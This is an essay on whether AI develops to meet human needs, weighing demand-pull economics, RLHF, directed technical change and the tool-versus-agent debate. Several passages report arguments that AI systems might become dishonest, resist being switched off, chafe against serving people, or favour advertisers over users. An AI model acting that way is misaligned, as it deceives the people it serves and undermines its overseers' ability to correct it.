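# Does AI Develop to Meet Human Needs? The Argument, the Evidence, and What the Public and Experts Expect

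## The claim that AI develops to meet human needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as answering a question, translating a letter or writing software. Most of the public first encountered today's AI as a chatbot, a program that replies to typed questions in ordinary language. Companies now also sell AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps towards a goal with little human input.

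Many people expect AI to develop to meet practical needs, because people ask machines for help with chores and problems, and developers improve whatever helps. Others expect competition, investors, training methods or the systems themselves to take AI in directions nobody asked for. Much of policy depends on which view is right. If buyers steer AI, governments can treat it much like other products, one market at a time, but otherwise someone else has to steer it.

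### How its proponents put it

One of the plainest versions of this claim comes from Noga Arikha (2015), a scholar at the Warburg Institute in London and the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris. She was answering that year's question from the website Edge to scientists and writers, "What do you think about machines that think?" Nearly 200 people replied, according to *What to think about machines that think* (Bensinger, 2015). The prompt raised the possibility of a superintelligence that threatens human survival, and Arikha's essay is a reply to that worry.

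Arikha writes that people have always made the objects they needed to survive, "from weapons to garments and shelters", and have always pictured their minds in terms of their latest machines, once hydraulic pumps and now computers. Nobody can master today's technologies alone, so people easily imagine them as creatures with minds. She thinks they misunderstand minds, because human thinking depends on a body with hormones and neurotransmitters, on bodily emotions, and on a social life. Computers have none of these and are simply "good at tasks". She concludes that machines will continue "to evolve according to our needs" until someone replicates an embodied, emotional being, which she does not believe anyone can do.

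The argument has a gap just before that last step. If machines never feel anything, it follows that they will not think as people do, but not that human needs will govern their development. That conclusion requires a further premise, that only a creature with feelings could divert a technology from human needs. Arikha does not argue for this premise, and it is doubtful, since firms and wars can also divert a technology. Her own list of useful objects begins with weapons, which meet the needs of whoever holds them.

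June Gruber and Raul Saucedo, a psychologist and a philosopher whose essay appeared alongside Arikha's, shared her view of the mind but not her forecast. They gave the example of a hiker who meets a mountain lion and has both thoughts ("I need to stay calm") and feelings (fear, surprise). Recent research, they argued, treats the two as one process rather than two that interact. They saw no good evidence that computers process information this way, but they left open whether some future artefact might. They drew no conclusion about whom such machines would serve.

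Kate Jeffery's *In Our Own Image* (2015) also starts from human needs. Jeffery, a neuroscientist at University College London, argues that the only rational reason to want thinking machines is to improve our lives, so they will have to take on the tasks we would rather not do. Many of those tasks involve other people, so the machines will need social cognition, which means telling friends from strangers and predicting how kinds of people behave. They will also need to recognise emotions and have working equivalents of their own. An owner might want a machine that can never hurt anyone, but others could exploit such a machine, and Jeffery expects people to soon remove the limit to gain an edge over their neighbours. She expects machines to become dishonest for the same reason. If a machine also has the curiosity and creativity that make it worth having, it may start to imagine being free and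 to "chafe at the limitations" of service. Half-jokingly, she suggests programming in a devotion to owners that resembles religion.

Two essays in the same collection begin with machines that do useful work, but they disagree about whether such work requires a humanlike nature. The chatbots of 2026 draft condolence letters and argue over invoices, which supports Arikha on the narrow point that a machine can do social tasks without a body. It does not settle whether the training that produces this skill also produces something that functions as a motive. Jeffery's argument requires only that it does, and parts of her argument don't require even that. In her account, the machines' owners remove the safety limits because they want to win, which can go badly even if the machines have no wish for freedom.

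In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. This definition leaves the goal open. Animals want to survive because natural selection gave them that drive, and in some species, including humans, intelligence became a way to gain dominance. AI systems did not evolve this way, so their intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it". Zador and LeCun add that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and cooperate without clear hierarchies, while orangutans are intelligent and mostly live alone, so dominance seems more closely linked to testosterone than to intelligence.

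The usual reply is that a machine needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off if staying on would help it finish its task. Still, Zador and LeCun's argument shows that high intelligence alone does not imply a desire for power. They nevertheless expect militaries to use AI as a weapon, cite an estimate that it may eventually displace 47 percent of US jobs, and warn of growing inequality. They say armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war, but under human command throughout.

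The most recent statement of the claim, and the one most grounded in economics, comes from Séb Krier, who works on policy for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system able to do most of the mental tasks people do) at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He posted it on the social network X in November 2025, and New Savanna's *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"* (2025) reproduces it. Krier complained that people debating AI focus on supply, meaning research and ever larger models, as if the systems developed in isolation. He wrote that they are "pulled and shaped by downstream demand, cost constraints, and efficiency needs". He therefore predicted many specialised products and models of different sizes, close to what the researcher Eric Drexler calls AI services, rather than the single all-knowing agent that others predict.

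Krier explained more of the mechanism in *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, an episode of the economists Benzell and Fradkin's podcast. He argued that large models cost too much to run for anyone to use the biggest one for every trivial query. Much of what a business knows is also local and unwritten, so somebody has to build software that connects the model to private data, permissions and preferences. That software is close to the customer and gets shaped to what consumers and businesses want. He said he was "definitely not sure" of this, and in an earlier thread, which New Savanna (2025) also copied, he listed "Agents can still be tools" among several uncertain opinions. His job as a policy specialist at a company that sells AI is a reason to check his argument against spending and usage, but not to dismiss it.

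### Three claims that travel together

"AI develops to meet human needs" sounds like one proposition. It usually contains three, and people slide between them:

1. The demand claim: what people ask for and pay for decides which AI systems developers build.
2. The no-aims claim: those systems pursue nothing beyond the tasks people give them.
3. The benefit claim: the outcome serves the people whose needs the argument invoked.

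Krier argues for the demand claim. Zador and LeCun argue for the no-aims claim and also list harms that could occur even if it is true. Arikha's premises about bodies and emotions bear mostly on the no-aims claim, but her conclusion states the demand claim. Her words "our needs" also suggest a benefit that nothing earlier in the essay supports.

The claim that AI has no aims of its own is complicated by two meanings of "autonomy". In *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*, an essay from the early years of driverless taxis, François Chollet used the word for artificial minds that set their own goals and exist for their own sake. He judged such minds to be science fiction for the foreseeable future. Engineers now mostly use it to mean acting without step-by-step human approval. An agent that books a trip on its own is autonomous in this weaker sense, though it may have no goals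 beyond those its user gave it. Citing the spread of agents against Chollet, or citing Chollet to show that agents will remain under human control, therefore confuses the two meanings.

The demand claim and the no-aims claim can both be true of software that fails to meet the need it was bought for. Suppose a company buys a scheduling assistant that reads everyone's calendar, finds a free slot and sends the invitations. The company buys it because arranging meetings by email wastes hours, so the demand claim holds. The software has no purpose of its own and does what users ask, so the no-aims claim holds too. But arranging a meeting of six people used to take a dozen emails, and that nuisance kept the number of meetings down. Now that it takes one sentence, the staff have twice as many meetings within a few months, and the free mornings in which they did their work have been broken into scattered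 half-hours. Every request was reasonable and the software met all of them, but the staff have less time than before.

No one in this story is malicious. It would help to design the assistant to keep two mornings a week free. It will do so if the buyer asks, but the buyer is the company, which may prefer full calendars.

The problem also depends on who pays for the AI. In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them* (2018), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos expected everyone to have a "digital double" within a decade or so, an assistant that knows its owner well enough to haggle over cars and sit through first-round job interviews. He was confident that AI systems have no will of their own, because people write the goals and can check the results. But he noted that a company that depends on advertising might not be the right one to run such an assistant.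 The assistant could suggest lunch at whichever restaurant paid for the placement, fulfilling the user's request while putting the advertiser's interest ahead of the user's. Domingos wanted a new kind of "data bank" whose first duty would be never to use the digital double against its owner. He thought people would have to create this institution, and he did not expect it to result simply from AI systems following the goals they are given.

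Other combinations are possible. If researchers build a system out of curiosity and it turns out to benefit millions, the benefit claim holds for that system but the demand claim does not. Jeffery's machine is entirely a product of demand, yet it ends up with aims of its own. So evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the others. Sales figures are good evidence of demand but almost no evidence of how a system behaves when nobody is watching it, and a perfectly obedient system may still leave its users worse off.

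### Need, want, request and effective demand

Much of the confusion between the claims comes from the word "need". From here on, a need is what would benefit a person, whether or not the person knows it. A want is what the person desires. A request is what the person asks a system to do, and effective demand is what someone is willing and able to pay for. In the scheduling case, an employee needs unbroken time to work and wants less fuss over meetings. She types "find an hour for the six of us this week", and her employer pays for the subscription. The software responds directly to her typed request, while its developer responds mainly to the subscription. Neither gets information about her need for unbroken time unless someone makes the effort to provide it.

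Instructions and purchases are both incomplete evidence of what people need. Domingos warned that AI systems tend to take instructions literally and deliver what people asked for instead of what they wanted. His example is a passenger who tells a self-driving car to reach the airport on time at all costs. Purchases leave out the buyer's purpose. Cosmos Institute's *The Division of Judgment* points out that one customer buys a book to settle an argument and another buys it to retrain for a new career, and the merchant never has to know which. One of the great merits of prices is that they let people trade without this information, but it also means that a developer who studies revenue learns that people bought the product and has to guess why.

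The widest gap is between what people need and what they can pay for. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas borrows Tom Cunningham's parable of an island where 100 workers and 10 owners of capital live on fish and coconuts. Imas asks who would buy the extra output if machines did most of the work and wages collapsed. If machines caught all the fish and the workers lost their pay, the workers would need as much fish as before, but that need would not count as effective demand because they couldn't pay. O'Reilly makes the general point in *AI and the Next Economy* that demand requires "broadly distributed purchasing power". A technology that develops to meet effective demand serves people's needs in proportion to their money, and AI may itself change who has that money.

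If "need" means whatever people pay for, then every product that sells meets a need, including slot machines, and the claim that AI develops to meet human needs is true by definition. To be a factual claim, it has to allow for a system that people requested, bought and used but that did them no good. People's own views of what they need still matter. Economists often treat choices as the best available guide to welfare, partly because outsiders who claim to know better have a poor record. That is a good reason to consider surveys of what people say they want alongside records of what they buy.

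The proponents differ, without remarking on it, over whose demand counts. Arikha writes of "our needs" and Zador and LeCun of goals "we" set, while Krier has consumers and businesses in mind. The writer Nicholas Carr, replying to the same Edge question on his blog Rough Type (2015), expected machines to keep doing the bidding of "their human programmers", a far smaller group than humanity.

At least five parties influence how AI develops. Users make requests, often on free accounts. Employers buy systems for staff who may have had no say in the choice. Governments also buy systems, and Domingos feared that an authoritarian government could use detailed models of individuals to restrain them. Investors fund systems that do not exist yet, guessing what customers will later buy, so their money can replace revenue from customers for years. Developers have their own purposes. DeepMind's founders,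 Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, who answered the Edge question in the same year as Arikha, hoped that AI would help with "our toughest global challenges" and said that the benefits would depend on applying it with care. This was their own sincere view of human needs, and no customer had asked for it. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* goes further and traces the whole vocabulary of AI policy to about 50 people in a small subculture, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area.

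A more modest position is that people still have to make AI fit human needs, because need alone does not shape how it develops. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, took this position in a keynote that appears in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He describes his project as a way to think about how people should adapt to AI and how they should adapt AI "to the needs of society and the economy".

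### Where requests enter the making of a model

How much a request can shape an AI system depends on how developers make it. A language model starts as a very large collection of adjustable numbers. Developers gather text, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token, so it is about 4.6 for a probability of 1 percent and 0.7 for 50 percent. Over trillions of tokens, an automatic procedure repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers to reduce the average penalty. No user has asked the model for anything yet, so human needs affect this stage only indirectly, through questions and answers that people once wrote for each other. The resulting model does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?",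 it may continue with more quiz questions, because web pages often do.

Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model to imitate examples of good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two replies to the same prompt, and a second model learns to score replies in a way that matches those choices. In the standard version, if reply A scores *a* and reply B scores *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(*a*−*b*)), so equal scores mean 50 percent and a two-point lead means about 88 percent. Developers then train the assistant to produce replies that score well. The textbook chapter *AGI Systems* lists RLHF beside Constitutional AI, in which a model judges replies against written principles, replacing some of the human ratings. Developers also reward the model for succeeding at tasks with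 checkable results, such as writing programs that must pass a test.

Users' requests influence training at this stage, but mostly indirectly. The developer chooses which prompts to train on. The person comparing replies is usually a stand-in for the user, with a few minutes to decide and no stake in the outcome. Their choice records which reply looked better. Nobody in the process routinely measures whether that reply would have benefited the user a month later.

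The model receives the user's own words at deployment. If a business has built a product on the model, it normally writes standing instructions that the model receives before anything the user types. A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. In an agent, the model chooses an action, such as opening a file or sending an email, and the surrounding software carries it out, returns the result and asks for the next action. A single sentence from the user can set off hundreds of actions that the user never specified, and the model has to rely on its training for everything the sentence left out.

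After that, developers learn from how people use their products. They study ratings and complaints, some train models on users' conversations, and all look at what sells before deciding what to build next. The demand claim relies mainly on this feedback, which gives developers rather little detail. When a customer cancels a subscription, the developer learns that something was wrong, but usually not what it was.

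## What economics and the history of technology say about demand

Economists were debating whether demand steers technology in general sixty years before chatbots appeared. Demand-pull is the view that invention goes where users and buyers want it. The rival view, technology-push, is that invention goes where science and technique make progress possible, and people find uses for the results afterwards. If demand-pull is right about technology in general, even the limited feedback AI developers get from their customers might be enough to steer them over time.

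### Schmookler's railroads

Jacob Schmookler, an economist at the University of Minnesota, made the classic case for demand-pull in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966). He had already set out the problem in a progress report, *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (1962). Every invention builds on earlier knowledge, but that knowledge alone does not explain why an invention often arrives long after it becomes possible, or why only some of the useful inventions that are possible ever appear. Schmookler looked for the answer in what inventors and their backers expected to gain and spend.

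Schmookler's best data came from American railroads, where share prices, investment and patents rose and fell together over about a century. Share prices reached their all-time high in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. If waves of invention had set off the waves of investment, patents should have risen and fallen first. Instead, they usually changed direction one to three years after investment did. Since the Patent Office took a year or two to grant a patent, invention and investment roughly coincided. Schmookler also found no obvious case of science triggering an important invention in railroading, farming, paper making or petroleum refining, though many refining and paper inventions could not have been made without chemistry.

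He noticed that railroad invention declined after about 1910 because trucks and cars had drawn investors and inventors away. Another invention had therefore partly caused the fall in demand for railroad inventions, which complicated his own account.

Schmookler's 1966 book rested on two premises, which Scherer (1982) summarised in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* before retesting them. The first is that many people can invent and that they turn their skill to whatever pays. The second is that a larger market attracts more invention, partly because a successful invention earns more there and partly because more people run into the problems that need solving. Schmookler compared up to 23 industries and found that differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92 percent of the differences in the number of patents on equipment for use in those industries, whoever invented it. He argued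 that chemical and electronics firms invented more than others because they had more scientific knowledge, but that they aimed their inventions at whichever industries were buying.

Scherer used a much broader sample. His team of four students read some 15,000 patents that 443 large US companies had received in 1976 and 1977, and identified the industries that would use each one. Investment accounted for about 54 percent of the variation in equipment patents across 245 industries. For patents on industrial materials, measures of demand accounted for only 15 to 20 percent. Demand and patenting were still linked, but much more weakly than in Schmookler's small and rather old-fashioned set of industries.

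Neither result proves that demand caused the inventions. An industry with rich technical possibilities will attract both investors and inventors, so investment and patents will rise together even if the technical possibilities came first. Investment in 1974 also predicted the patents slightly better than investment in 1972 or 1973 did, which is puzzling because the inventors had probably done much of their work by then. Scherer thought this could be chance, or that corporate inventors see good markets coming and start early.

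### When every success counts as demand

By the late 1970s, several studies of individual firms had concluded that market demand was the main influence on innovation, and people were citing them in debates over government policy. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) reviewed these studies in *The influence of market demand upon innovation* and found many of their conclusions invalid. In economics, demand means how much people will buy at each price, but most of the studies used the word for almost any influence on innovation that involved users.

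Suppose a researcher classifies a successful product as driven by demand because an engineer at the company recalls noticing that customers had trouble with the old one. That is weak evidence, because customers have trouble with nearly everything. People needed a cure for tuberculosis for thousands of years, so the need cannot explain why antibiotics that cured it arrived in the 1940s.

The choice of cases makes the problem worse. According to AcaWiki's summary, *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, Mowery and Rosenberg also objected that researchers had selected cases by their outcome and had often studied commercial success instead of invention. Any product that sells must have offered something buyers wanted, so a sample of successes will seem to confirm demand-pull even if every product in it began with a scientist's curiosity and no customer in mind. Mowery and Rosenberg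 still thought demand was necessary, but they thought technology was crucial too and that demand could not explain innovation alone. Fourteen years later, Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, still found the combined research on push and pull inconclusive.

Chatbots arrived when they did mostly because of changes on the supply side: chips got faster, the web provided plenty of text to train on, and training methods improved. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so they clearly meet some demand, but people in 1985 would also have liked a machine that drafts letters and explains tax forms.

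Demand can also come after the invention. Melvin Kranzberg, a historian of technology, reversed the old proverb in what he called his second law, "Invention is the mother of necessity." His best example in *Technology and History* (Kranzberg 1986) comes from eighteenth-century textiles. It had taken about four spinners to keep one weaver supplied with yarn. John Kay's flying shuttle let weavers work so fast that spinners could not keep up, and inventors began mechanising spinning. The new machines then made so much yarn that weaving had to speed up again. Cars likewise created a need for highways, traffic signals and parking meters. Kranzberg agreed that each of these answered a specific need, but the need would not have existed without the car.

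AI has also created needs of this kind. Schools that buy software to detect machine-written essays had no use for it in 2020. Its developers can truthfully say that customers asked for it, but it would be odd to count its sales as evidence that AI follows human needs, because part of the industry is earning money from a problem that the rest of it created.

Kranzberg stopped short of concluding that technology determines history. He quoted the medievalist Lynn White's remark that a new device "merely opens a door" and does not force anyone through it, then asked who decides which doors to open and whether anyone can turn back afterwards. Those questions are harder to answer than whether technology push or demand pull drives innovation, and economists have made more progress on the first than on the second.

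### How expected profit directs invention

The theory of directed technical change starts from a firm that could work on several inventions and has money for only some. For each candidate it estimates

expected profit = *s* × *n* × (*p* − *k*) − *c*

where *s* is the chance that the project succeeds, *n* is the number of buyers, *p* is the price each will pay, *k* is the cost of serving each buyer, and *c* is the cost of developing the invention. A larger market raises *n*, richer customers raise *p*, and better science raises *s* or lowers *c*. Firms put their money where the result is highest. Schmookler's two sides, demand and knowledge, thus enter the same calculation, and asking which of them "really" drives invention is a bit like asking whether length or width determines the area of a field.

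Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, gave the theory its best-known modern form in 2002. He compared the profit from inventing for two groups of workers, *H* skilled and *L* unskilled. If skilled workers become more numerous, inventions for them have more users, which he called the market-size effect. But the goods skilled workers make also become cheaper, so inventions that help produce those goods earn less, which is the price effect. With existing technology held fixed, the relative profit from inventing for skilled workers is proportional to (*H*/*L*)^((σ−1)/σ), where σ measures how easily the economy can substitute one group's work for the other's. If σ is 2, doubling the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers raises that relative profit by about 41 percent. If σ is 0.5, the same doubling halves it. So more users usually attract more invention, but not always.

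Some of the best evidence on how market size affects innovation comes from medicines. The effect is hard to measure directly because a good new drug enlarges its own market. In 2004, Acemoglu and Joshua Linn avoided this problem by using changes in the age of the US population. As the large generation born after the Second World War grew older, the market for drugs that middle-aged people take expanded, independently of scientific progress. Acemoglu and Linn estimated that a 1 percent increase in the potential market for a type of drug led to a 4 to 6 percent increase in the number of new drugs of that type. Some of those were generic copies, which take little inventing, but new non-generic drugs increased too. This is much stronger evidence for demand-pull than a correlation between patents and investment, though it comes from an industry in which patents protect profits unusually well.

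The profit formula can also quantify the gap between need and effective demand. In an invented example, a small AI company can afford to develop one of two products. One lets farmers in poor countries photograph a sick plant and learn what is wrong with it. The other checks contracts for law firms and banks. Each would cost $15 million to develop and has an even chance of working.

| | Crop helper | Contract checker |
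|---|---|---|
| Users | 20 million farmers | 2,000 firms |
| Benefit to each user | $30 | $25,000 |
| Total benefit | $600 million | $50 million |
| Price each can pay | $0.50 | $20,000 |
| Cost of serving each | $0.20 | $2,000 |
| Total margin if it works | $6 million | $36 million |
| Expected margin | $3 million | $18 million |
| Expected profit | −$12 million | $3 million |

The farmers' need is twelve times as large, but the company builds the contract checker because its revenue from the farmers would depend on the fifty cents they would pay, not the crops they would save.

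A charity could reverse the decision by promising to add $2 for every farmer who uses a working product. The expected profit on the crop helper would rise to $8 million, and the charity would pay $40 million, only if the product worked, for a benefit of $600 million. Cheaper development would help the farmers too. If the company could adapt an existing general model to recognise plant diseases for $2 million, the crop helper would earn an expected $1 million without the charity. A company with money for only one product would still choose the contract checker, but another company would now have reason to build the crop helper. AI developers build a large model once and then adapt it to many uses, and cheap adaptation makes it worthwhile to serve customers whom no one would have built a model for. Those customers still have little influence over the general model, which its developer will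 train with the highest-paying customers in mind.

### A test on 307 industries

If firms invent what they expect to sell, growing markets should attract more invention. In *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, Hötte (2021) found no such pattern in 307 US manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2012.

Hötte placed the industries in two networks, one based on the goods they bought from each other and the other on which industries' patents cited which. If demand pulls, for example, growth among computer makers should lead to growth among the chip makers who supply them, and a growing market for chips should lead to more chip patents. If technology pushes, new ideas in chips should lead to more chip sales and to new patents among computer makers. Hötte treated two industries as closely connected if one supplied at least 5 percent of the other's inputs or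 bought at least 5 percent of its output, and she used a similar rule for patent citations. She then ran regressions on data at five-year intervals to see which changes came first.

Her results supported technology-push. Industries whose technical opportunities expanded later grew faster and patented more, mostly because of advances in the industries whose ideas they built on. The effect was strongest after 2000. She found no support for demand-pull as a driver of growth or invention. In the patent data, an industry even tended to invent slightly less after other industries made more use of its inventions, perhaps because its technology had matured.

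Her industry rankings illustrate the result. In 1977–82 semiconductors ranked third in patents, with about 14 times the average industry's stock, but were not among the ten largest industries by output. They entered that list in 1997–2002 and topped it by 2007–12. This is the pattern we would expect from technology-push, but output in these figures is adjusted for price, so an industry whose products rapidly get cheaper and better appears to grow faster than its sales do.

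Demand did matter to workers. Industries that became more important suppliers to the rest of manufacturing tended to employ more people and use less capital. Technology-push went along with a shift from production work to jobs such as supervision, sales and finance. Hötte therefore suggests that who gains from a change depends partly on whether it comes from demand or from technology.

This is limited evidence against the demand claim about AI, because it is one study and earlier ones went the other way. Geroski and Walters (1995), which Hötte includes in her literature survey, found that changes in output caused changes in innovation and found no effect in the opposite direction. Her timing test may also miss demand that inventors anticipate. If chip makers start work because they expect computer sales to rise, the patents will come before the sales and the case will look like technology-push.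 Scherer's puzzle about 1974 suggests that inventors do sometimes anticipate demand, and AI companies that spend far ahead of their revenue hope they are doing the same.

The data also fit AI poorly. Hötte notes that patents capture radical inventions better than they capture how people adopt and use a technology. AI developers publish some of their most important methods as papers and keep others secret. The data cover manufacturing, whereas a chatbot is a service. Her figures stop in 2012, the year neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by wide margins. Sales between industries measure what firms buy from each other, not what would benefit households, so no version of this test could support or refute the benefit claim.

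The study does refute the idea that demand normally drives technology and that AI would need some special reason to be an exception. Walsh's (1984) finding on the chemical industry, which Hötte also reports, seems a better guide. Breakthroughs in that industry created markets, and the growing markets then led to a series of smaller improvements. AI appears to have followed a similar order. Researchers developed language models well before there was much of a business in them, and customers then began to influence which versions developers made smaller, cheaper or better at writing software. Krier's argument that demand shapes AI systems is convincing about the second stage but explains much less about the first.

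### Which kinds of AI pay

Even if profit does guide AI from here on, it could do so badly. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) worry in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* that firms will use AI too much to replace workers and too little to give them new tasks.

Their argument depends on a difference between two kinds of technology. Automation, in which machines take over tasks that people used to do, makes firms more productive, but it always reduces workers' share of income and may reduce the total demand for their labour. Other technologies create tasks in which people have the advantage. When machines took over farm work from the nineteenth century onwards, new jobs in factories and offices more than made up for the loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo think new tasks have been too scarce in recent decades. The worst case for workers is what they call "so-so" automation, in which a machine is just good enough for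 a firm to buy but not good enough to make anyone much richer. An example would be an automated phone line that costs less than a receptionist but gives callers worse service.

AI could also create tasks for workers. For example, software could track how each pupil responds to different ways of teaching and recommend lessons to suit. Schools might then need more teachers, with a wider range of skills. Similar tools could let nurses and technicians offer more diagnosis and treatment.

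Acemoglu and Restrepo give many reasons why the market might not supply these even if they are useful, and the most concrete concerns tax. The US and other Western countries tax employment and subsidise investment in equipment. Suppose a clerk earns $50,000, the employer pays another $5,000 in payroll tax, and software can do the job for $52,000. The firm saves $3,000 by switching, although the clerk would cost $2,000 less than the software without the tax. This also encourages inventors to develop machines that replace clerks, because they can sell more of them. Firms don't count the social value of employment, such as happier people and better citizens. Once one approach is ahead, researchers crowd into it even if another would have been more productive. Some of the most promising uses also need things that software companies cannot supply, like school budgets for more teachers, or hospitals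 willing to let nurses do work that doctors now do.

These are good reasons to doubt that the market gets the balance right, but they do not show how far off it is. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that there was no definitive evidence that money was going to the wrong kind of AI. Their strongest evidence concerned industrial robots, which had reduced employment and wages in the places most exposed to them. A robot that welds car doors can do little else, but the same chatbot can help a teacher tailor lessons to thirty pupils or allow a tutoring company to get rid of its tutors. With general-purpose models, much of the choice between automation and new tasks has passed from the inventor to the buyer, and the tax incentive applies equally to buyers.

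The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied to this line of thinking in 2023, arguing that automating a task can help more workers than it harms, depending on whose task it is. London taxi drivers used to spend years memorising the streets. Navigation software automated that skill, which hurt the drivers who had it but let far more people earn money by driving. The economists think researchers and governments should look at who gains and loses from AI instead of trying to sort it into tools that automate and tools that assist.

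This seems right as a criticism of the labels. A policy of discouraging automation would have discouraged navigation software, protecting a skilled group at the expense of people with fewer options. But the reply does not answer most of the original case. A tax system that favours machines over people still pushes firms to automate more than they otherwise would, whoever benefits. Theory cannot settle the main disagreement, which is how often AI will raise the value of ordinary workers, as navigation software did, and how often it will work like the phone line.

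Governments have also directed AI by funding it. *The direction of technical change in AI* (Iori, Martinelli and Mina, 2021) examined 114,670 AI patents that the US Patent and Trademark Office granted between 1976 and 2019. Federal agencies, national laboratories and other government departments owned 929 of them, under 1 percent, and about 3,600 acknowledged government funding. The paper traced the chains of citations from each patent through later inventions to measure how much of the field's later development built on it. By that measure, government-funded patents had a profound influence on AI despite their small number, and patents that public bodies filed themselves had the most. The influence was greatest in the early phases and faded as private incentives took over.

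Iori and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that officials simply backed areas that were going to flourish anyway. They compared funded patents with similar unfunded ones, among other checks, and their general results held. The sample has the usual limits of patent data and covers only the United States.

This funding is hard to classify as push or pull. Much of it supported research with no market in sight, which is the standard picture of technology-push. But the Navy, the Army and the Air Force owned well over half of the 929 patents, and armed forces have specific problems they want solved, so they were in a sense the first customers. Arikha probably was not thinking of military demand when she wrote that machines evolve "according to our needs", but it may be the best example of her claim from AI's early decades.

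Neil Lawrence, the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge, thinks the public's needs are losing out now that private money dominates. In *Mind the Gap*, he recalls 2017 research by the Royal Society and the polling firm Ipsos MORI. British participants wanted AI to help with health, education, security and social care, and said they were not interested in art made by AI. Eight years later, he writes, AI had become remarkably good at creative work but had not given people the help they wanted.

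Lawrence blames what he calls the innovation flywheel. A company invests in research, develops new products, and puts the money they earn into more research. Each round favours products whose value is easy to measure and charge for, and the value of social care is hard to measure and hard to charge for. The flywheel repeats the profit formula described earlier year after year, so a market slightly too poor to attract investment in the first round falls further behind in each later one.

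The contrast between art and care probably also arose because art was easier to automate, a cause Lawrence gives less weight. Developers could train image models on billions of pictures from the web, and a bad picture harms nobody. In care, medical records are private, mistakes can kill, and some of the work is physical, such as lifting a patient out of bed. Even if every developer had been a charity, AI might well have been able to make pictures before it could nurse patients. People in 2017 may also have misjudged what they would enjoy using, since hardly any had seen a machine make a decent picture.

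His remedy is to begin with the people who have the problem. He points to Data Science Africa, an organisation whose members have worked since 2015 with farmers, medical centres and the ministries responsible for them. He wants projects like these to free up people's time, and wants people to spend some of that time teaching others what they learned. He wants to avoid repeating the failures of large public IT projects. Britain's health service cancelled its Lorenzo records system at a cost he puts at over £10 billion. Faults in Horizon, an accounting system for British post offices, led to the wrongful prosecution of people who ran branches. The Post Office was a paying customer for Horizon throughout, but the branch managers who had to use it had no say in the purchase.

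## Whether requests for help lead to tools or to independent agents

Someone planning a trip could use two kinds of AI program. One lists flights and leaves the booking to her. The other books the flight, moves her Thursday meeting and emails the hotel. Customers seem to influence a technology most once a market for it exists, so it matters which of these programs they will pay for.

A tool AI answers or advises and leaves the action to a person, while an agent takes the action itself, such as making a booking. Tools appeal to people who worry about AI because nothing happens until someone approves it.

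### Google Maps as a model for AI

The best-known case for tools is Karnofsky's (2012) *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote it to explain why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of AGI. The institute expected an AGI to maximise a utility function, a formula that scores possible states of the world, and hoped to find one that would be safe for humanity. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 percent even if 100 of the world's most qualified people had checked the formula. He thought the institute had overlooked a safer design.

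Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It compares routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. Tools and agents both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. A tool then summarises the answer for a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. Most software calculates and acts in separate steps, so programmers can usually leave out the second. Karnofsky therefore thought that tools should be "our default picture of how AGI will work".

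One objection was that a tool needs data and might do something dangerous to get it. Karnofsky replied that the tool could work with the data it had and recommend collecting more. He added that people could stop reviewing particular steps once those had proved reliable. This is sensible, but a tool gradually becomes an agent as people let it take more steps without review.

Other people told him that someone would build an agent anyway, to gain power before rivals did. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theories, so security measures were needed to stop them. He may be right about a rogue laboratory, but he overlooks ordinary customers, such as travellers tired of filling in booking forms, who can create demand for agents without wanting power over anyone.

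### Drexler's services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) extended the case for bounded systems into a theory of how AI as a whole would develop. Eric Drexler, who was known for his work on nanotechnology, wrote it at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He argued that practical demand gives people little reason to build an independent agent.

He starts from the premise that AI comes out of research and development. Engineers design, train, test and release a system, and the released product need not contain the tools that made it. A translation program, for example, doesn't need to be able to build translation programs. Nor does each system have to learn only from its own experience. Developers of self-driving cars can pool the experience of a whole fleet and send every car the same update. People easily imagine an AI that becomes smarter through its own experience because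 they learn and act with the same brain.

He then argues that AI is valuable for the tasks it performs, such as driving a car or proving a theorem. He uses "AI service" to mean one that delivers a bounded result using bounded time and resources. Such a service could still be extremely capable. The best possible translator might need a deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but it would translate the text it was given and then stop.

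The remaining premise is that AI could improve faster and faster as more AI research becomes automatic, without the self-rewriting agent that many people expected to produce superintelligence. Drexler reasons that if AI can gradually automate all human tasks, and AI research consists of human tasks, then AI can gradually automate AI research. By 2017 researchers were already using programs to search for better network designs and training methods, though people had to define what to search through.

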